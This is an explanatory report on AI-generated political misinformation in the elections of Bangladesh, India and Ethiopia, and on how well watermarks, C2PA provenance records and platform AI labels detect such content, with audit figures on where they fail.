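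The date of the study may matter even more. Alt News, a fact-checking site, describes 2025 in its *Year in review* as the year Indian fact-checkers finally had to confront AI content directly. The Caravan's *Inside the shadowy world of political content propagation* reports that by December 2026, an AI video was mocking the Uttar Pradesh opposition leader Akhilesh Yadav by showing him as a pole dancer, ahead of the 2027 state election. One video does not establish a trend, and nobody would take this one for real footage, but 1.1% is still best treated as a baseline for 2024. If researchers repeated the study now with the same filter, a low count could mean that the filter no longer recognised the images.

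Findings can depend as much on which groups are studied as on the year. Gondwe (2025), in *AI-Driven Disinformation and Political Influence on WhatsApp in South Africa's 2024 Elections*, identified AI deepfakes as one factor in the spread of false political stories in 47 groups with 6,283 users. These groups were politically active, whereas only about 10% of the groups in Nemani and Garimella's data were explicitly political. The South African study also used Gondwe's AI-powered verification tool, MyFactChecker, and the weak results for automatic labels in India are a reason to read the study's findings carefully. Both results can be right, since AI falsehoods may be concentrated in political groups and hardly noticeable elsewhere.

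A low average can also hide a local fake that does real damage. An image posted once in the donated groups had a 10% chance of entering the random sample that Chauchard and Garimella checked. The chance of appearing at least once rose to 65% for an image posted ten times and 88% for one posted 20 times. The sample was therefore likely to include anything that circulated widely in those groups. But Uttar Pradesh has more than 220 million people, and a forged notice about moved polling stations might reach only a few groups in one town in the last two days before the vote. Probably none of those groups would be among the 6,500.

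## Election records from Bangladesh, India, Ethiopia and elsewhere

Fact-checkers' election records cover much of what is missing from the donated WhatsApp data, such as video, local candidates and the last hours before a vote. The fullest recent records come from Bangladesh, which voted on 12 February 2026. AI-made items were a steady minority of the falsehoods fact-checkers found there, and most of the others could be made with little more than a photo editor or an old video.

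### Bangladesh's falsehoods by format

Raso reviewed the work of nine fact-checking organisations from 11 December, when the authorities announced the election schedule, to 20 February. The organisations debunked 1,185 distinct political falsehoods, of which 528 concerned the election itself. About 12% of the 528, or roughly 63, were made with AI. Graphic cards made up 54.5% of the documented cases. They imitated the cards that Bangladeshi news outlets post on Facebook, with a logo, a photograph and a headline. Videos made up 30.3%, still images 9.3% and plain text 2.1%.

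Of all 1,185 political falsehoods, 150 were AI-made, so other kinds were about seven times as common. The gap was wider in 2024, when cheapfakes were over 20 times as common as deepfakes in Bangladesh, according to a count cited in Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The two counts use different definitions, but the change is large enough that AI's share has probably grown. The 2025 figure falls in between, with one in ten fact-checks concerning AI-generated content, according to Asia News Network's *Misinformation in Bangladesh rose by 30 percent in 2025* (2026).

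Kapoor and Narayanan's other ratios do not fit well with the idea that AI fakes are concentrated where defences are weak. Cheapfakes were about ten times as common as deepfakes at one Indian fact-checker in 2024, but only seven times as common as AI-generated content in the United States. AI therefore seems to have made up a larger share of known falsehoods in English, the best-defended language, than in Bengali. American fact-checkers may be better at recognising AI, which would exaggerate the difference.

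### The last 48 hours

Bangladesh bans campaigning for the 48 hours before polls open. In those two days fact-checkers recorded 95 election falsehoods, or nearly 48 a day, compared with 11 or 12 a day during the campaign. Only 11 AI-made political items appeared in the same period. Raso suggests that short claims about cancellations and withdrawals were easier and faster to produce than synthetic video.

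A rumour that a candidate has withdrawn is useless once the polls close, so a forger probably has little reason to spend long improving it. Someone who has already made one card with a television channel's logo can make the next by changing the name and the constituency. People also shared real videos of army drills, staged to prepare for attacks on polling stations, as evidence of ballot-box theft. Dismislab (2026), a Bangladeshi fact-checking organisation, found that one such video, posted with a plea to stay at home, had at least 170,000 views.

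The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it seems. Election falsehoods were 88% of the political falsehoods checked in those two days, so there were about 108 political falsehoods in all. The 11 AI-made ones were about 10% of them, compared with about 12% both before and during the campaign by Raso's daily averages. AI-made items became more frequent, at between five and six a day compared with about two a day over the whole period, but the rest increased slightly more proportionally. With so few AI-made items, the difference could easily be chance.

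### Candidates who had not withdrawn

Between 10:28 pm on the eve of the vote and 12:47 pm on polling day, Dismislab (2026) recorded in its live log false claims that eight candidates had withdrawn. Two of the cases involved AI videos. In the first, Ataur Rahman Khan Angur, an independent in Narayanganj-2, appeared to withdraw in favour of his rival Nazrul Islam Azad. Dismislab published its correction at 11:42 pm, about eight hours before polls opened. Google's SynthID tool, which looks for a hidden watermark, had identified the video as AI-made, and Angur had posted videos denying the claim. Rahman recounts in *Night of rumours* that a Facebook post then claimed that Azad had withdrawn in favour of Angur.

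The second video appeared on polling day in Khagrachhari, a hill district in the south-east. A man who looked like the independent candidate Samiran Dewan apologised to his supporters and urged "all hill people" to vote for Dharmajyoti Chakma, another independent. A page supporting Chakma posted a 44-second cut of it. A forged card in the name of the local news site CHTNews also circulated, with the claim that Chakma had withdrawn in favour of Dewan. *Dueling false claims circulate about Khagrachhari candidates' withdrawal*, by the Dismislab fact-checker Neeti Chakma, describes how the organisation checked the video and the card. CHTNews disowned the card, each candidate said he was still running, and the public detection tool Deepfake-O-Meter gave a 100% probability that the video was AI-generated.

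The two fakes are useful to compare because they spread the same kind of lie in the same race on the same day. Dismislab corrected the card at 11:58 am and the video at 12:47 pm. AI may have made the lie about Dewan more convincing but not much harder to check, since a candidate can settle the question by appearing in public. At 11:09 am, a verified page supporting Dewan posted a video of him visiting polling centres. There is no equally obvious person to deny a rumour that polling stations have moved.

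Even this quick correction came more than five hours into nine hours of voting. In its haste, Dismislab also included in its first graphic a post from a page that had only mentioned rumours of a withdrawal, and it had to apologise. The full written check appeared on 14 February, two days after the vote. It was in Bengali, but many people in Khagrachhari speak Chakma, Marma or Kokborok at home.

Fake candidate withdrawals have circulated in Bangladesh and elsewhere. Raso's *Fake News of Candidate withdrawing from election circulated on Facebook* describes a deepfake of Abdullah Nahid Nigar, an independent in the Gaibandha-1 constituency, which circulated on polling day in January 2024. In Buenos Aires in 2025, a viral deepfake showed a candidate withdrawing and endorsing a rival, according to Diari Catalunya's *Malicious AI use in elections affects almost half of the world's countries* (2026).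 Spanish has plenty of fact-checkers, so attackers evidently need an imminent vote for this tactic, not a poorly defended language.

### Why the counts disagree

Several other groups counted AI content around the same election. FactWatch, one of the nine organisations in Raso's review, classed 16% of its 94 cases as AI-generated, according to Dhaka Tribune's *How disinformation engineered Bangladesh's electoral narrative* (2026). With so few cases, the margin of error is about plus or minus seven percentage points, so the figure is consistent with Raso's 12%. FactWatch classed only 21% as fake news cards, but it sorted falsehoods by tactic rather than format. A card with an invented claim could presumably have gone into its largest category, fabricated claims without any source.

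The EU Election Observation Mission's *Preliminary Statement* (2026) reports 161 AI-generated videos from Bangladesh's election. Over half promoted Jamaat-e-Islami, the largest Islamist party, and a fifth promoted the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP), which won. The rest, fewer than 50, contained invented statements or cloned politicians' voices. *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh's 2026 election* (2026), from the media network Global Voices, describes a study of 72 AI-manipulated items. *The social media battlefield* (2026), also from Global Voices, mentions nearly 97 that the newspaper The Daily Star found on Facebook.

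| Where the count appears | What it covers | AI-made items |
|---|---|---|
| Raso | 1,185 debunked political falsehoods | 150 (13%) |
| Raso | The 528 of these about the election | About 63 (12%) |
| Dhaka Tribune | 94 falsehoods debunked by FactWatch | About 15 (16%) |
| Global Voices | AI-manipulated items in fact-checks | 72 |
| Global Voices | AI-generated items on Facebook | Nearly 97 |
| EU Election Observation Mission | AI videos, whether or not they deceived anyone | 161 |

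Only the first three rows give a share, and each is a share of fact-checkers' output. That output depends on what the fact-checkers noticed, thought worth checking and managed to resolve. They worked mostly from public posts on platforms such as Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X. A rumour that stayed in private groups, or in a language none of them spoke, would not appear in the counts.

The overlap between organisations gives a rough idea of how much they missed. In an earlier analysis of a single month, Raso (2026), in *Fake alliances, seat-sharing, and surveys shape election disinformation narratives*, found that the nine organisations had published 103 reports on 89 different election falsehoods. Had they been working through a small pool of falsehoods, they would have kept checking the same ones. Suppose that each falsehood attracts λ reports on average, and that the reports arrive independently.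 Then a share *e*^(−λ) of falsehoods attracts no report, and those that attract any have an average of:

λ / (1 − *e*^(−λ))

Setting this equal to 103/89 gives a λ of about 0.3. In that case, about 74% of the month's election falsehoods went unchecked, and the real total was around 340. This estimate may be too high because fact-checkers probably avoid repeating one another's work, or too low because they favour popular claims. The Daily Star documented 220 cases over about the same month, according to Dawn's *Bangladesh election* (2026), but it counted disinformation from party-aligned accounts on any topic.

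Fact-checkers can also debunk an AI-made item without realising that AI made it. Nearly 70% of Raso's AI-made election falsehoods were videos and about 24% were images, so roughly four items were audio or text. Text and cloned voices are cheap to make, so it seems more likely that fact-checkers did not encounter or recognise them than that hardly anyone made them.

### Reach and effect in Bangladesh

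A Facebook page called Uttarbongo Television posted AI-generated clips of invented voters. Its most popular one, in which a fruit seller criticises the BNP for 28 seconds, passed 8 million views, according to The Daily Star's *They look like voters. They're AI*. In another, a woman with one arm complains that a party cheated her over a disability card. Prothom Alo's *AI-generated videos spread disinformation online, authorities yet to act* reports that she closely resembles a real garment worker who lost an arm when the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in 2013. Many viewers seem to have thought such clips were real.

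But other AI videos hardly spread. In *Viral police officer's statement about election survey is AI-generated*, Tabassum checked a video of a synthetic policeman announcing poll results. One copy on Facebook had 783 views at the time. The drill video, with 170,000 views, falls between the two. These examples show only that AI content can spread very widely in Bengali. We would need view counts for all 1,185 items, each recorded the same length of time after posting, to tell whether it usually spreads further than other falsehoods.

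It is even harder to tell whether any of this changed votes. In the study that Global Voices describes, 47 of the 72 AI-manipulated items targeted the BNP, and the EU observers found that posts from accounts supporting Jamaat and its youth-led ally had ten times the views of posts supporting the BNP. The BNP still won a landslide, so dominating social media was not enough to win. But the party might have won by more without the attacks, or attackers may have targeted it because it was already ahead.

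Local fakes could matter more. Dismislab found that the winning margin was under 5,000 votes in 22 of the 300 constituencies. With 127.7 million registered voters and a turnout of 59.44%, about 250,000 people voted in an average constituency, so a margin of 5,000 disappears if 1% of those voters switch from the winner to the runner-up. A convincing fake video of a candidate withdrawing could conceivably do that in a close race, but there is no evidence that one did.

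The harm also included violence and intimidation. The EU Election Observation Mission found that manipulated online narratives often set off the mob attacks that people feared, and it described attacks on the newspapers Prothom Alo and The Daily Star as coordinated online. The Assam Tribune's *AI misinformation influenced Bangladesh polls* cites a report by the non-profit Activate Rights on explicit AI images of women candidates. This kind of intimidation could keep women from standing for election, but a count of false claims about the election would tend to miss it.

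### India: persuasion without much deception

Interviews with the people who make political content help explain why deceptive AI fakes were a minority. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, spoke to 72 people in Taiwan and India around the two places' 2024 elections. In Taiwan they interviewed fact-checkers, officials and others who track manipulation. In India they also interviewed political consultants, influencers and advertisers. They sorted AI portrayals of candidates by whether the use of AI was obvious and whether the portrayal was flattering:

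| | Obviously AI | AI use hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | "Soft fake", such as a cloned voice singing | "Auth fake", such as a dubbed speech that the candidate approved |
| Hostile | "Deep roast", such as a face swapped into a comic film scene | Deepfake in the narrow sense, such as a speech altered to add a controversial remark |

The other three kinds of fake were far more common than the hostile, hidden fakes people had expected. One Indian consultant said he deliberately made an image of a candidate cartoonish, because people who liked its message did not care whether it was real. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a prominent soft fake from Indonesia's 2024 election, in which AI-generated cartoon avatars softened the image of Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, who won the presidency.

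The classification covers portrayals of candidates, so Uttarbongo Television's invented voters do not fit easily into it. These voters praise one party or attack another, no real person approved them, and they are more effective if viewers think they are genuine.

Daepp and colleagues argue that legal and reputational risks limit hostile deepfakes more than cost or technical quality does. Indian creators feared arrest, and influencers with valuable accounts could lose future work if they deceived people. Fact-checkers noticed that fewer people used ElevenLabs to clone voices after it began charging a dollar a month, apparently because paying tied users to their real names. Daepp and colleagues also doubt Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that distribution is the bottleneck, since campaigns can pay influencers or buy posts from content farms.

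This seems right for people who work under their own names. The interviews are much weaker evidence about anonymous operators, whom the researchers did not interview. Creators who say they turned down unethical jobs may also be presenting themselves in a good light. India did have some hidden fakes in 2024. In April, police complaints followed from synthetic videos in which two film actors seemed to endorse a party, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

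The interviews also contain direct evidence that AI makes it easier to work in another language. A consultant from northern India had local staff elsewhere who used ChatGPT to translate their language into English for him. He could understand the broken English, and said he could now work in any part of the country. He still needed the local staff, which is consistent with Schroeder and colleagues' forecasts for Africa. Defenders had adapted more slowly. Most fact-checking organisations still published text articles while propaganda was moving to short videos, and most video platforms have no reverse search for tracing a clip to its source.

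The risk to its reputation did not stop the Assam branch of the BJP from openly publishing hateful AI-generated videos in September 2025, ahead of the 2026 state election. The videos depicted Muslims as illegal immigrants and targeted leaders of the opposition Congress party. Congress filed police complaints, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Video by Assam BJP Sparks Communal Tensions and Legal Action* (2025). A detector of synthetic video would have helped little, because the party released the videos under its own name and the harm didn't depend on anyone mistaking them for real footage.

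Officials expect far more deepfakes in 2027, when seven Indian states vote. An unnamed official quoted in *Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls; agencies flag UP, Punjab, Manipur* (Nanjappa, 2026) said hostile groups would go from five or ten deepfake videos a day to at least 100 to 150 as the elections approached. At that rate, they would produce about as many each day as the EU observers found in Bangladesh's whole campaign. Other officials warned of voice-cloning campaigns sent directly to rural phones through WhatsApp. These security officials have reasons to prepare for the worst, and they gave no method for their forecasts. The predicted volume is possible because making 150 videos a day is now cheap, but that doesn't mean people would watch them.

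### Ethiopia: weak defences and clumsy fakes

Code for Africa's *Ethiopia* (2026) describes how the country voted in June 2026 during armed conflict in several regions, amid complaints that areas such as Tigray were excluded. Ethiopia seems to have no equivalent of the nine-organisation count in Bangladesh, so the evidence is mostly individual cases. MultiFact Check's *Monthly Report* (2026) called May the most consequential month in recent memory for false content in Ethiopia, because of the content's quality and concentration rather than its volume.

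On 6 June, days after the vote, a Facebook page with just over 2,000 followers claimed in Amharic that the election board had cancelled the results in most of Wolayita Zone and ordered a new vote. CARD, an Ethiopian rights organisation, noticed that the Amharic letters in the post's AI-generated image were oddly arranged. According to CARD's *Election Related Fact-Checking Report* (2026), the post gathered over 1,500 likes, 140 shares and 150 comments. That is a lot for such a small page, but it does not show how many readers believed the claim.

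Bad Amharic also exposed an earlier fake, from May 2025, in which someone put synthetic speech over a real video of Adanech Abebe, the mayor of Addis Ababa. AFP Fact Check (2025) noted that the accent was wrong and that the lips barely moved during some phrases. A synthetic-speech detector then gave a probability of more than 99% that the audio was fake. The shortage of data seems to have hindered the attackers here, as Schroeder and colleagues thought it might, because any fluent speaker could have noticed the mistakes without a detector. But these are only the fakes that somebody caught, and a well-made Amharic recording would be less likely to appear in a fact-checker's report.

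Language offers no such protection against images without words. In September 2026 a coalition of seven armed groups attacked Ethiopia's federal army on several fronts. Within days, people on Facebook were sharing an image of an army drone supposedly shot down by the rebels. allAfrica's *Ethiopie* (2026), a report from the French broadcaster RFI, explains that the drone in the image had a propeller on its wing and two camera turrets, while the real model has only one turret. A detector attributed the image to Google's Gemini 3. RFI also debunked an older kind of misinformation, a video of captured soldiers that dated from 2021. It published both checks in French, which few Ethiopians read.

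Older methods were also common around the election. CARD's fourth weekly report lists five cases and labels one as AI-generated imagery. The others include a forged newspaper front page and an out-of-context video attributed to the wrong person. If readers first saw the corrections in these weekly reports, some rumours would have circulated for several days beforehand.

Some of Ethiopia's AI videos inflamed people without needing to deceive them. Several concerned Assab, an Eritrean port that many Ethiopian nationalists want. *AI and visual propaganda are being used to stoke tensions* (Tesfaye and Pohjonen, 2025) describes one that circulated on TikTok and X and was shared by a former state minister. A creator later told AFP Fact Check (2026) that he used free tools such as Gemini and ChatGPT. One of his videos showed Ethiopia's army chief chasing Eritrea's president down a dusty road, and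 a commenter replied that Ethiopia would take back all of Eritrea. Eritrean accounts answered with a video of Ethiopian troops surrendering. These videos resemble the hostile but obvious portrayals that Daepp and colleagues found in India, but they circulate in a region where war is a real possibility.

Corrections often don't reach the people who need them. An editor at the Ethiopian fact-checker HaqCheck said in the Reuters Institute's *In Ethiopia, fact-checking can be a matter of life and death* that its online checks in English and Amharic mainly reached educated city dwellers who were already sceptical. A false claim on Facebook could be repeated in a village square hundreds of miles away within days. *Multilingual Misinformation Pathways in Ethiopia* (Aynalem, 2026) shows that claims often pass between Amharic, Afaan Oromo, Tigrinya and Somali when people translate them or forward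 screenshots. A translated claim can reach people who can't read the correction unless someone translates that too.

### What global databases count

Global databases contain surprisingly few AI incidents. Kapoor and Narayanan analysed all 78 incidents in WIRED magazine's collection for the 2024 elections and found no intent to deceive in 39. A similar list by the German Marshall Fund has 133 entries. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* cites 215 instances across 50 countries from the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE). CIVICUS calls them all deepfake disinformation, but IPIE (2025) describes its database more broadly, as incidents of generative AI use in elections, and emphasises campaigning.

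Nine organisations in Bangladesh found 150 AI-made political falsehoods in ten weeks, which is more than two-thirds of the IPIE's worldwide total for 2024. AI tools had improved in the meantime, but that can hardly explain the whole difference. The IPIE worked from media reports, so it could count only incidents that made the news. In *The good, the bad, and the obscure*, Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters (2026) merged two tracking projects into one of the first systematic analyses of AI use in the 2024 elections, limited to uses that came to public attention. Merging the two lists would not add incidents missed by the press if both projects relied on the same newspapers.

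An incident reaches such a database only if someone notices it, someone establishes that AI made it, and an outlet that the researchers follow reports it. In an invented example, the chances of these three steps are 90%, 80% and 70% for a fake video of an American candidate. Multiplied together, they mean that about half of such videos reach the database. For a fake voice note in Bambara, the most widely spoken language of Mali, the chances are 20%, 20% and 10%, so only four in every 1,000 do. At these rates, Mali could have ten times as many fakes as the United States and still contribute less than a tenth as many entries.

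A low count for a country is very weak evidence that it has few fakes, because the number of recorded incidents depends partly on where journalists are. Cheapfakes are also undercounted, probably more so than AI fakes, because an old video with a false caption is rarely international news. The finding that cheapfakes outnumber AI fakes is therefore safer than any ranking of countries. CIVICUS (2025) likewise concludes that cheapfakes, narrative manipulation and coordinated fake accounts remain the most common threats across the Global South.

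### Genuine recordings dismissed as fake

Politicians can benefit from deepfakes without making any, by claiming that a genuine recording is fake. Kapoor and Narayanan think fears about AI misinformation are exaggerated, but they still count this benefit, known as the liar's dividend, among the real dangers.

A small calculation shows how it works. Let *q* be the share of damaging recordings that are fake, and suppose that politicians always deny the fake ones and also deny a share *d* of the genuine ones. The chance that a recording is fake, given that the politician denies it, is:

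*q* / [*q* + (1 − *q*)*d*]

If politicians deny every fake recording and half of the genuine ones, and 1% of all damaging recordings are fake, about 2% of denials are true. If 12% are fake, as in the Bangladeshi election falsehoods, about 21% of denials are true. The comparison is only illustrative, because the 12% is a share of falsehoods, not of recordings. The more common people think fakes are, the more a politician gains by falsely denying a genuine recording, so exaggerated warnings about deepfakes can help liars too.

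Well-documented cases of the liar's dividend in small languages are scarce, partly because someone first has to establish that the recording is genuine. WITNESS's Ghanaian case, in which a candidate disowned his own speech, shows that this can be hard even for experts. In Myanmar, doubt about a genuine Burmese video of Phyo Min Thein came partly from online detectors, which flagged it as fake and gave anyone who wanted to dismiss it an apparently scientific reason. Detectors that raise many false alarms in a language can therefore add to the liar's dividend in that language.

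The same doubt can weaken honest denials. On polling day, voters in Khagrachhari could watch one video in which Samiran Dewan withdrew and another in which he said he was still running. The second came from a verified page, and he could appear in person at polling centres. A candidate with no verified page, in a district where few people could travel to see him, would have found it much harder to prove that his denial was real.

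## Provenance marks and AI labels: how they work and what audits found

A hidden watermark might have shown voters that AI made the video in which Samiran Dewan withdrew, and a signature could have shown that the other video came from his own campaign. Software reads these provenance marks without processing any speech, so they should work as well in Chakma or Khumi as in English. Dismislab has already used Google's SynthID to check Uttarbongo Television's clips of invented voters. The tool found a watermark and indicated that AI had made or edited both the sound and the pictures, The Daily Star reports.

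A provenance mark is useful only if the generator adds it, the file keeps it and an app shows it to someone, and any of these steps can fail.

### Signed metadata

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the main standard for signed metadata. It works roughly like this:

1. The AI tool or camera that makes a file writes a record of when and how it did so.
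2. It calculates a digital fingerprint of the file, then signs the record and the fingerprint together with a secret key.
3. Any editing program that supports the standard adds its own changes to the record and signs again.
4. A platform checks the signature. If it is valid, the platform can show users a label or the record itself.

A valid signature shows which key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that the record can still be false, and C2PA (2025) does not claim otherwise. Someone could also post a correctly signed video of an old riot as today's.

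If any program that handles a file doesn't support the C2PA standard, the provenance chain breaks and nobody can repair it, according to Magnet Forensics' *C2PA and media authentication*. Few phone makers have built the standard in. heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?* lists Google's latest Pixel phones and Samsung's recent Galaxy range, which most people in rural Bangladesh probably can't afford.

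Removing the provenance record takes no skill. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and some platforms delete it during upload, as *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) explains. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave out the step that writes the record.

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that to deter removal, people would have to treat a missing record as suspicious, which would be fair only if genuine files carried records too. At present a missing mark is very weak evidence. Let *b* be the share of items that are AI-made, and *m* the share of those that still carry a readable mark. If no genuine item carries an AI mark, the chance that an unmarked item is AI-made is:

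*b*(1 − *m*) / (1 − *bm*)

If 5% of items are AI-made and 30% of those keep their marks, an item without a mark has a 3.6% chance of being AI-made, not much lower than the 5% for an item nobody has checked. If 90% kept their marks, the chance would be about 0.5%.

Signatures could also help with the forged news cards that made up most of Bangladesh's election falsehoods. If a news outlet signed its cards, a fact-checker could confirm that one was genuine in seconds, without calling the newsroom. But ordinary readers would have to notice that a forged card had no signature, which seems unlikely while so few genuine cards have one.

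### Hidden watermarks

A hidden watermark is part of the picture or sound itself, so deleting the file's metadata doesn't remove it. In a typical image system, one neural network makes tiny changes to the pixels and another is trained to detect them. Audio watermarks alter the sound in ways people can't hear.

How well watermarks survive editing depends on the system and the edit. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that SynthID's image watermark survives common edits more than 99% of the time. In a Reuters analysis, *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own*, Vyas and Davis (2026) tested Meta's newer system on 40 images from Meta's own generator. Meta's checker recognised all 40 originals but missed 55% of them after the reporters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy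 cropping could destroy the signal.

Journalists at EBU Spotlight (2026) also saw SynthID miss an AI-generated image when someone had photographed it on a screen, and they warn that heavy compression can cause failures. No published test seems to measure how many watermarks survive being sent through WhatsApp. One round of compression may do little harm, but the mark could weaken each time someone saves the file, adds a caption and sends it again.

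The company that makes a generator has to add the watermark and also provide a way to read it. EBU Spotlight describes four public checkers, each of which recognises only its own company's output:

| Checker | What it can examine | Whose output it recognises |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID, through Gemini | Images, audio and video | Google |
| OpenAI's tool | Images and audio | OpenAI |
| Meta's tool | Images, audio and video | Meta |
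| TikTok's tool | Images and video | ByteDance, including TikTok and CapCut |

OpenAI has adopted Google's watermark, but OpenAI's checker still covers only its own products. A tipline with a suspicious video would have to try several checkers, and if none found a mark, the video could still have come from another company's model or an open model. Users of open models can often delete the code that adds the watermark. Some developers build the mark into the model itself, which makes it harder to remove, but according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, no watermark is secure against a determined attacker with full access to the model.

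Attackers can also forge watermarks. *Media Integrity and Authentication* describes moving a watermark from an AI image to another file as difficult but possible. A politician's supporters could in theory add one to a genuine recording, giving him seemingly technical evidence that it is fake. This would be more serious than a missing watermark, because a detected watermark is otherwise very good evidence that a file is AI-made.

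### Text watermarks and translation

A text watermark has to be in the choice of words. In the best-known method, called KGW, a secret key and the preceding tokens divide the model's vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list before each new token. The model then slightly favours green tokens. A detector with the key counts them and calculates:

*z* = (*G* − γ*n*) / √(*n*γ(1 − γ))

Here *n* is the number of tokens, *G* the number of green ones, and γ the share that would be green by chance. If γ is 0.5 and 130 of 200 tokens are green, *z* is 4.2, above the threshold of 2.33 that about 1% of unmarked texts would exceed by chance. Many forwarded messages are only about 40 tokens long. At that length, the same proportion of green tokens gives a *z* of only 1.9, so the detector would miss the watermark.

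Forwarding a text doesn't weaken its watermark, because the words stay the same. A screenshot also preserves it if someone copies the words out accurately. But translation replaces nearly all the tokens. *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) was the first test of this. The researchers had two models answer 500 English prompts and translated the answers into four languages. The watermark's strength typically changed by more than 80%, and on average it fell sharply. It survived no better in French and German than in Chinese and Japanese. The researchers also asked a model questions in Chinese and translated its answers into English, which reduced the AUROC for the three watermarks tested to between 0.54 and 0.67, where guessing scores 0.5.

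*Is Multilingual LLM Watermarking Truly Multilingual?* (Mohamed and Gubri, 2025) extended the test to 17 languages. The table shows the share of watermarked English texts that detectors caught after translation, at a 1% false positive rate.

| Translated into | Plain KGW | KGW with words grouped by meaning | KGW with back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 22.4% | 28.0% | 58.2% |
| Ukrainian | 21.0% | 22.2% | 54.2% |
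| Hindi | 12.0% | 19.4% | 64.4% |
| Tamil | 8.2% | 17.2% | 50.4% |
| Bengali | 6.8% | 18.0% | 60.4% |

The grouped method puts words with the same meaning, such as "house" and "casa", on the same list, so a word stays on its list when translated. Detection is still lower in Bengali and Tamil than in French, probably because models' vocabularies contain few whole words in those languages, so most words are split into fragments. Detection in Ukrainian is nearly as good as in French, although Mohamed and Gubri class Ukrainian as low-resource, so that label alone doesn't predict how well detection works.

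Their own solution is back-translation, in which software translates a suspicious text into as many as 20 other languages, picked from 133, and keeps the strongest watermark score. This catches about nine times as many Bengali texts as the plain method and removes the disadvantage relative to French, though it still misses four in ten. It requires software that can translate the language, but even a poor translator is enough. An attacker who uses machine translation needs one too. The developers also need 500 human-written texts in each candidate language to correct for chance differences. In Tamil, for example, one model's most frequent token made up 21.5% of the text, so the score depended heavily on which list that token was on.

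An attacker could also have the model write directly in the target language. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested six watermarks on text generated directly in 11 languages. SynthID's text watermark was the most reliable. Its detection rate averaged over 99% for base models, but between 60% and 94% for models trained to follow instructions, which are closer to the chatbots people use.

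Detection was sometimes better in other languages than in English. With one combination of watermark and model, the detector caught 82% of Hindi texts but only 17% of English ones. With another, it caught no texts in any language until the researchers set a separate threshold for each language, which raised the average detection rate to 80%. Borrowed thresholds caused similar problems for the Kazakh detectors. All 11 languages tested are in the top two of Joshi and colleagues' six resource classes, so the results are weak evidence of how well detection would work in Hausa, and weaker still for Khumi.

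### What WhatsApp keeps and shows

WhatsApp compresses photographs sent in the usual way and removes their metadata, according to Citizen Evidence Lab's *Sending encrypted photos while preserving metadata* (2020). Citizen Evidence Lab recommends that human rights investigators keep the metadata by attaching pictures as documents, but someone passing on a rumour has no reason to do this.

That advice concerns ordinary camera data. SoftwareSeni's *Durable Content Credentials* lists WhatsApp among the apps that also remove C2PA records, but it is a software company's blog post and advises readers to test for themselves. However, Adobe's *C2PA metadata* explains that the records stay intact in images that businesses send through WhatsApp's message templates. An election commission could presumably use these templates to send signed notices about polling stations, but recipients would have to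 download the image and check it with another tool.

WhatsApp has started to show an AI label, but only in channels, which are public broadcasts. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp launches AI content label for channels on iOS* describes a gradual release to some testers in 2026, after a similar one on Android. The label covers media from any AI tool. A channel's administrator adds it, and nobody can then remove it. WhatsApp may also add it automatically in some cases. WhatsApp has not said which countries are included.

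Private chats seem to have no AI labels. An encrypted app could still show them, since the recipient's phone decrypts the file and could check its provenance signature without sending the company any information. WhatsApp would first have to stop removing the signature.

### Missing labels in Bangladesh

Open platforms expect people to disclose AI content they upload. Meta requires labels on realistic AI video and audio, but not on images, so someone who forges a news card with AI has no duty to label it. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* says that YouTube may add labels for creators who repeatedly fail to disclose AI content, or stop them from earning money from their videos.

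For Dismislab, Abrar and Islam checked whether AI-generated videos were labeled in Bangladesh in *Unlabeled AI-generated media floods election campaigns as platforms fail to enforce rules*. They collected every video that 21 Facebook pages and profiles posted between 1 and 15 January 2026, identified the AI-generated ones, and looked for labels. They did the same for the YouTube channels and TikTok accounts linked to those pages.

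| Platform | Accounts | AI videos | Without a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 21 | 576 | 60% |
| YouTube | 7 | 181 | 94.48% |
| TikTok | 2 | 50 | 100% |

These add up to more than 800 videos, including some on several platforms. Many showed invented voters. An old man in a market promised to vote for the BNP because it would give him a family card, and a woman in a village praised Jamaat's scales as the symbol of justice. Other videos featured police officers, children, and Hindu women who supported Jamaat. Commenters thanked the old man and blessed the woman, apparently believing both were real.

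Even when Facebook labelled a video, the label appeared only in the main app, not on a computer or in Facebook Lite, a smaller app for cheap phones and slow connections. Abrar and Islam cite an investigation by Mozilla and AI Forensics that found the same gap in TikTok Lite. If half of the views came through Facebook Lite or the web, and labelled videos were as popular as the others, only about 20% of views would have included a label. The true proportion is unknown, but people with the cheapest phones were the least likely to see a label.

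The sample cannot show how much of Bangladesh's political content was AI-made, because Dismislab chose pages that regularly posted AI videos. It also cannot give a reliable national rate of labelling. Videos from one page were probably made with the same tools and habits, so 576 videos from 21 pages are much less informative than 576 independent ones. One administrator told Dismislab they ran three of the pages, and the TikTok result could reflect the choices of only two people. But the pages were easy to find, and platforms that missed them would probably do no better with pages whose owners tried to avoid detection.

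Labels were also unreliable outside Bangladesh. In March 2026 a journalist posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms for Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67%. YouTube labelled about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram only 15 of 105 images. This is partly because platforms look for marks in different places. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* explains that Meta's generator used a metadata field that Instagram read but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, and that Pinterest recognised OpenAI's C2PA records but not Google's.

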